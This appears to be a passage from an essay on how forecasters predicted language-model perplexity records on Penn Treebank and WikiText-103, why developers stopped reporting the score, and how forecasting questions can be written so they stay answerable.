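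### Later forecasts on other benchmarks

In later contests, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters on Hypermind predicted scores for June 2022 of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The results were 50.3% and 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave the eventual results on these two benchmarks probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2%. Experts gave them 21.4% and 25%. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat either a "no change" rule or a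 simple extrapolation of the trend. Forecasts were more accurate in a more recent survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares the median forecasts of 421 people with results on five benchmarks. The medians were almost exactly right on two, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%), too low on two and too high on one. Scores on all these benchmarks were improving quickly, and developers could train on almost any text. On WikiText-103, eligible models had to learn from the same fixed text, so forecasters mainly had to judge whether anyone would publish a better method before the deadline.

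## When developers stop reporting the score

On 1 January 2025, Metaculus annulled Barnett's Penn Treebank question for the end of 2024. The question page shows no reason next to the result. The median forecast was a perplexity of 19.95, and the middle half ran from 12.66 to 20.37.

The most likely reason is that leading developers had stopped publishing the score. When the question opened in September 2021, the record was 20.5, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 still leads the archived OpenCodePapers table, followed by a 2019 result of 31.3. The table has only three results from after GPT-3, the best of which is 47.31.

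Many forecasters seem to have expected developers to stop reporting the score. They put half their probability at 19.95 or higher, which means little or no improvement in more than three years. But on the archived leaderboard, the record had fallen from 78.4 in September 2014 to 31.3 in April 2019, or about 1.7% a month. At that pace, it would have gone from 20.5 to about 8 by the end of 2024. If Metaculus had used the leaderboard to resolve the question, the answer would have been 20.5, just above the middle half of the forecast.

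### What OpenAI left out

GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on Penn Treebank without training on the benchmark's training text. OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, tested the same way, had a perplexity about 15 points higher.

OpenAI had tested GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and three other benchmarks made from Wikipedia, but it dropped all four for GPT-3 because their text was in the training data. English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on them 3.4 times on average. OpenAI also dropped One Billion Word because much of it was in the training data, but kept Penn Treebank because its newspaper articles predate the modern web. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

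Other developers kept reporting perplexity for a while. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its model Chinchilla gives WikiText-103 perplexities of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for the older Gopher. It warns that leaked test text may have helped Chinchilla, which had trained on four times as much data as Gopher. Neither result is on the archived leaderboard. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 has no score for WikiText-103 or Penn Treebank. It does include a graph of how well GPT-4 predicted a collection of OpenAI's own code, but the collection was private, so outsiders could not test their models on it.

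### Why the number fell out of use

Contamination is the best-documented reason, because OpenAI gave it for dropping WikiText-103. But OpenAI still published GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, even though a significant minority of the test also seemed to be in the training data. It did so after an analysis suggested that the overlap made almost no difference. A developer that wanted an uncontaminated Wikipedia score could also have collected articles written after its training data ended.

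Differences in vocabulary make perplexity scores harder to compare, but they haven't kept developers from reporting them. GPT-3 predicts pieces of words, and OpenAI still reported a Penn Treebank score for it. Perplexity per piece is easy to convert to perplexity per word, as the Megatron-LM paper does for WikiText-103.

Tuning models for chat may help explain why developers omit perplexity now, but it can't explain the omissions of 2020, because GPT-3 had no such tuning. Chat tuning shifts a model's probabilities away from those of ordinary prose, so its perplexity on newspaper articles can get worse while it becomes more useful. Developers can still score the untuned model, but outsiders often can't, because they may have access only to the tuned one, through a service that doesn't give the probability of every word.

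Developers probably stopped reporting perplexity mainly because they became more interested in what models could do. OpenAI sorted GPT-3's tests into nine categories, including translation and question answering, and gave the Penn Treebank result one paragraph. If developers had still been competing on perplexity, they would have had good reason to solve the other problems.

### Did perplexity miss the point of GPT-3?

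In an online discussion in late 2021, Barnett used Penn Treebank to argue that GPT-3 had been fairly predictable. Barnett had plotted the benchmark's history and thought GPT-3 had jumped only one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. This supported AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI would improve fairly smoothly.

The archived leaderboard roughly supports Barnett. GPT-3 cut the record from 31.3 to 20.5 in 13 months. At the earlier pace of 1.7% a month, that drop would have taken about 25 months, so GPT-3 was about a year ahead of the trend.

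The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that GPT-3 was important because making models bigger kept working when many people had expected it to stop, and because GPT-3 had abilities nobody had predicted, such as picking up a new task from a few examples, not because of its perplexity on Penn Treebank. The scores alone don't show that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful when one at 0.90 is mostly useless. Someone extending the line on Barnett's graph could predict perplexity two years ahead, but not when a model could write programs, break into computers or earn back its costs.

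Barnett answered that the claim was only about predictability, and that researchers do study how perplexity relates to other measures. In Google's work on a chatbot, perplexity was almost linearly related to people's ratings of whether the replies were sensible and specific. Barnett accepted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might appear suddenly, but found it suspicious that the supposedly sudden abilities were so hard to measure, and asked for a measurable example to bet on.

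Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was debating Christiano, agreed with gwern. Yudkowsky thought smooth curves could continue through the changes that matter without showing any sign of them. Christiano offered to predict revenue and benchmark scores instead.

Gwern's objection is more serious for a forecasting site, even though Barnett was right about the curve. Someone who knew in 2021 the exact perplexity of 2024's best model on Penn Treebank would still have known very little about what that model could do. The chatbot ratings are one link between perplexity and ability, but a forecaster would need many more.

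### Where the benchmarks survive

Researchers who design small models still use WikiText-103 because they can train several designs on the same text and compare them fairly, without needing to come near the record. *Long-Context Modeling via GSS-Transformer Hybrid Architecture with Learnable Mixing* (2026) uses it because it contains whole articles. *CS-VLM* (2025) compares five designs with 151 million parameters each. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, had a perplexity of 17.5, and the paper's own more efficient variant had 18.7.

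*Naju* (2026) presents a design that carries a running memory through the text. It scored 26.20 on WikiText-103, against 26.53 for a transformer and 27.37 for Mamba, an earlier design of the same general kind. Each figure is an average over three training runs and measures perplexity per word piece, not per word. The training text comes to 117.9 million pieces, compared with about 103 million tokens in the standard version. If the test text splits in the same proportion, 26.20 per piece is roughly 42 per word. The paper's scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the word-level records.

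Compression researchers use perplexity to measure how much worse a model predicts after they shrink it. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) does this with WikiText-2, a smaller relative of WikiText-103. With its method, the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-13B rises from 4.98 under light compression to 7.52 under heavy compression, compared with a rise from 5.31 to 14.20 with a rival method called SVD-LLM. On Penn Treebank, one heavily compressed model scored 50.71 with the new method and between 107 and 264 with six other methods. Contamination is less of a problem in these comparisons because every version of the model started from the same training data.

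In one paper, *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (November 2023), David Herel and Tomáš Mikolov did try for the record. They reached a perplexity of 13.29 on WikiText-103 by averaging the predictions of seven models, using weights they tuned on the validation text. kNN-LM got 53% of the weight and a newer model called MEGA got 29%, while two of the seven got none. Herel and Mikolov left out caches and dynamic evaluation, so 13.29 is probably not the lowest perplexity these models could reach.

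They also claimed a record of 47.31 on Penn Treebank, but they compared it with a single model's 52.38. The five combined models from 2018 had already reached 47.17. Even specialists can lose track of a benchmark's record when few people follow it.

### The end of Papers with Code

Forecasters and question resolvers then lost their main source of records. Papers with Code, which started in 2018 and later became part of Meta, shut down in July 2025. Coursera, an online course company, says the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, and that the data is still public. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), however, lists historical benchmark tables among the information that nobody can fully recover. Copies of the tables for WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank survive, but they aren't updated with results from new papers.

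Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said it would continue the project. Niels Rogge, who works there, described using AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards automatically, while checking the results personally for now. Codesota, another would-be successor, has no WikiText results, only an empty table titled *WikiText Perplexity* and wrongly labelled "higher is better".

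### The WikiText-103 question that is still open

Metaculus has one perplexity question left to resolve, the one with the last date in its WikiText-103 group. It closed to forecasts on 13 February 2025 and is due to resolve on 13 December 2026. In a notice to entrants, Metaculus said such long-range questions "might be the most important to answer".

The median forecast on Metaculus is 9.14, and the middle half runs from 6.84 to 11.8. Whether the answer falls inside that range depends mostly on the rules:

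| Rule | Candidate answer | Compared with the middle half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any training data | 2.4 (RETRO) | below |
| Any training data, but no retrieval | 7.16 (Chinchilla) | inside |
| Supplied text only | 13.29 (seven models combined) | above |
| Supplied text only, no combined models | 14.54 (kNN-LM, as rerun in 2023) | above |

The answer should be about 13.3. Metaculus restricted training data for the two earlier dates in the group, and it would be odd to drop that rule for the third. The 13.29 still appears to be the record under the rule, because the scores in the 2025 and 2026 papers above are all higher. Metaculus could annul this question as well, but it has less reason to because eligible results exist and it has already resolved the same question twice.

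The forecast looks like an extrapolation. To go from 15.79 in December 2020 to 9.14 in December 2026, perplexity would have to fall about 0.8% a month, between the two past rates of 0.6% and 1.2%. To reach 13.29, it would have to fall only about 0.2% a month. Forecasters who underestimated the change over one and two years may therefore turn out to have overestimated it over six.

The median stayed surprisingly low, given that users could revise their forecasts until February 2025, more than a year after the 13.29 result came out. From 13.29, the record would have had to fall by about 1.7% a month to reach 9.14 in time, faster than it fell in 2018 and 2019. Perhaps few users came back to update their forecasts, or perhaps many assumed that models with extra training data would count, in which case 9.14 was a reasonable forecast.

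### Writing questions that can still be answered

The simplest precaution is to name a second source in case the first one disappears. This would have helped when Papers with Code closed, but it doesn't help when developers publish nothing. Somebody also has to check the second source. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a leaderboard that software builds from published papers. It warns that the software may merge results from different test procedures, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable. Such a system could, for example, mix up perplexities per word with perplexities per piece.

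Herel and Mikolov propose that researchers publish the probability a model gave to each word of the test text, so that other people can easily combine the model with others. A resolver could also use these probabilities to recalculate the perplexity and see which unit the paper had used.

Question writers should also state what happens if no new results appear. For a question about a record, the natural rule is that the old record stands. Under that rule, Barnett's question would have resolved at 20.5 instead of being annulled, and forecasters who expected no change would have received credit. The drawback is that forecasters would partly be predicting what companies choose to publish, and question writers should make that clear.

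Restricting the training data that models may use can keep a question answerable for longer. MetaculusOutlooks restricted the February 2023 question this way, so Metaculus could resolve it from ordinary research papers even though the largest developers had stopped reporting the score. But such a rule also has to cover retrieval, combined models and dynamic evaluation.

A forecasting question can also rely on an organisation that maintains the results itself. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses a public dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that ranks models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Good Judgment Open will check the ranking at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day, and if two organisations tie, the one whose model got the score first wins. This leaves much less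 room for dispute than a literature search, as long as the dashboard is still running then.

The Hutter Prize is already a contest of this kind for text prediction. It rewards the best compression of a fixed one-gigabyte file of Wikipedia text, and Metaculus has asked about its record too. The size of the program counts against the entrant, which discourages memorising the text but unfortunately also discourages using a large model. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, gwern calculates that a model one terabyte larger that saves 0.01 bits per byte would make up for its extra size only after compressing about 800 terabytes of text.

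The essay proposes a replacement in which the organisers freeze each entry and then test it on later Wikipedia edits, which no model could have memorised. Every entrant would also see the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them, so a copy of the champion would score nothing. This would fix the contamination problem and give forecasters a number they could rely on, but it would be expensive, and the leading developers would have to agree to take part. It also wouldn't fully resolve gwern's own earlier objection, because people could still infer little about what the winning model could do from a forecast of its score.

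The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to score models on a single scale. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as the old ones become too easy, so the index doesn't depend on developers continuing to report any particular test. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

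Writing questions about the index is also difficult, partly because its scores are estimates. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.48 to 161.71 in mid-2026, but the 90% intervals are about six points wide and overlap almost completely, so noise could determine the answer to a question about which model is ahead. It would be much safer to ask how far the top score will rise over two years. Past scores may also change when Epoch AI adds data or changes its method, so the question writer should specify which version of the index to use and the day on which to read it.
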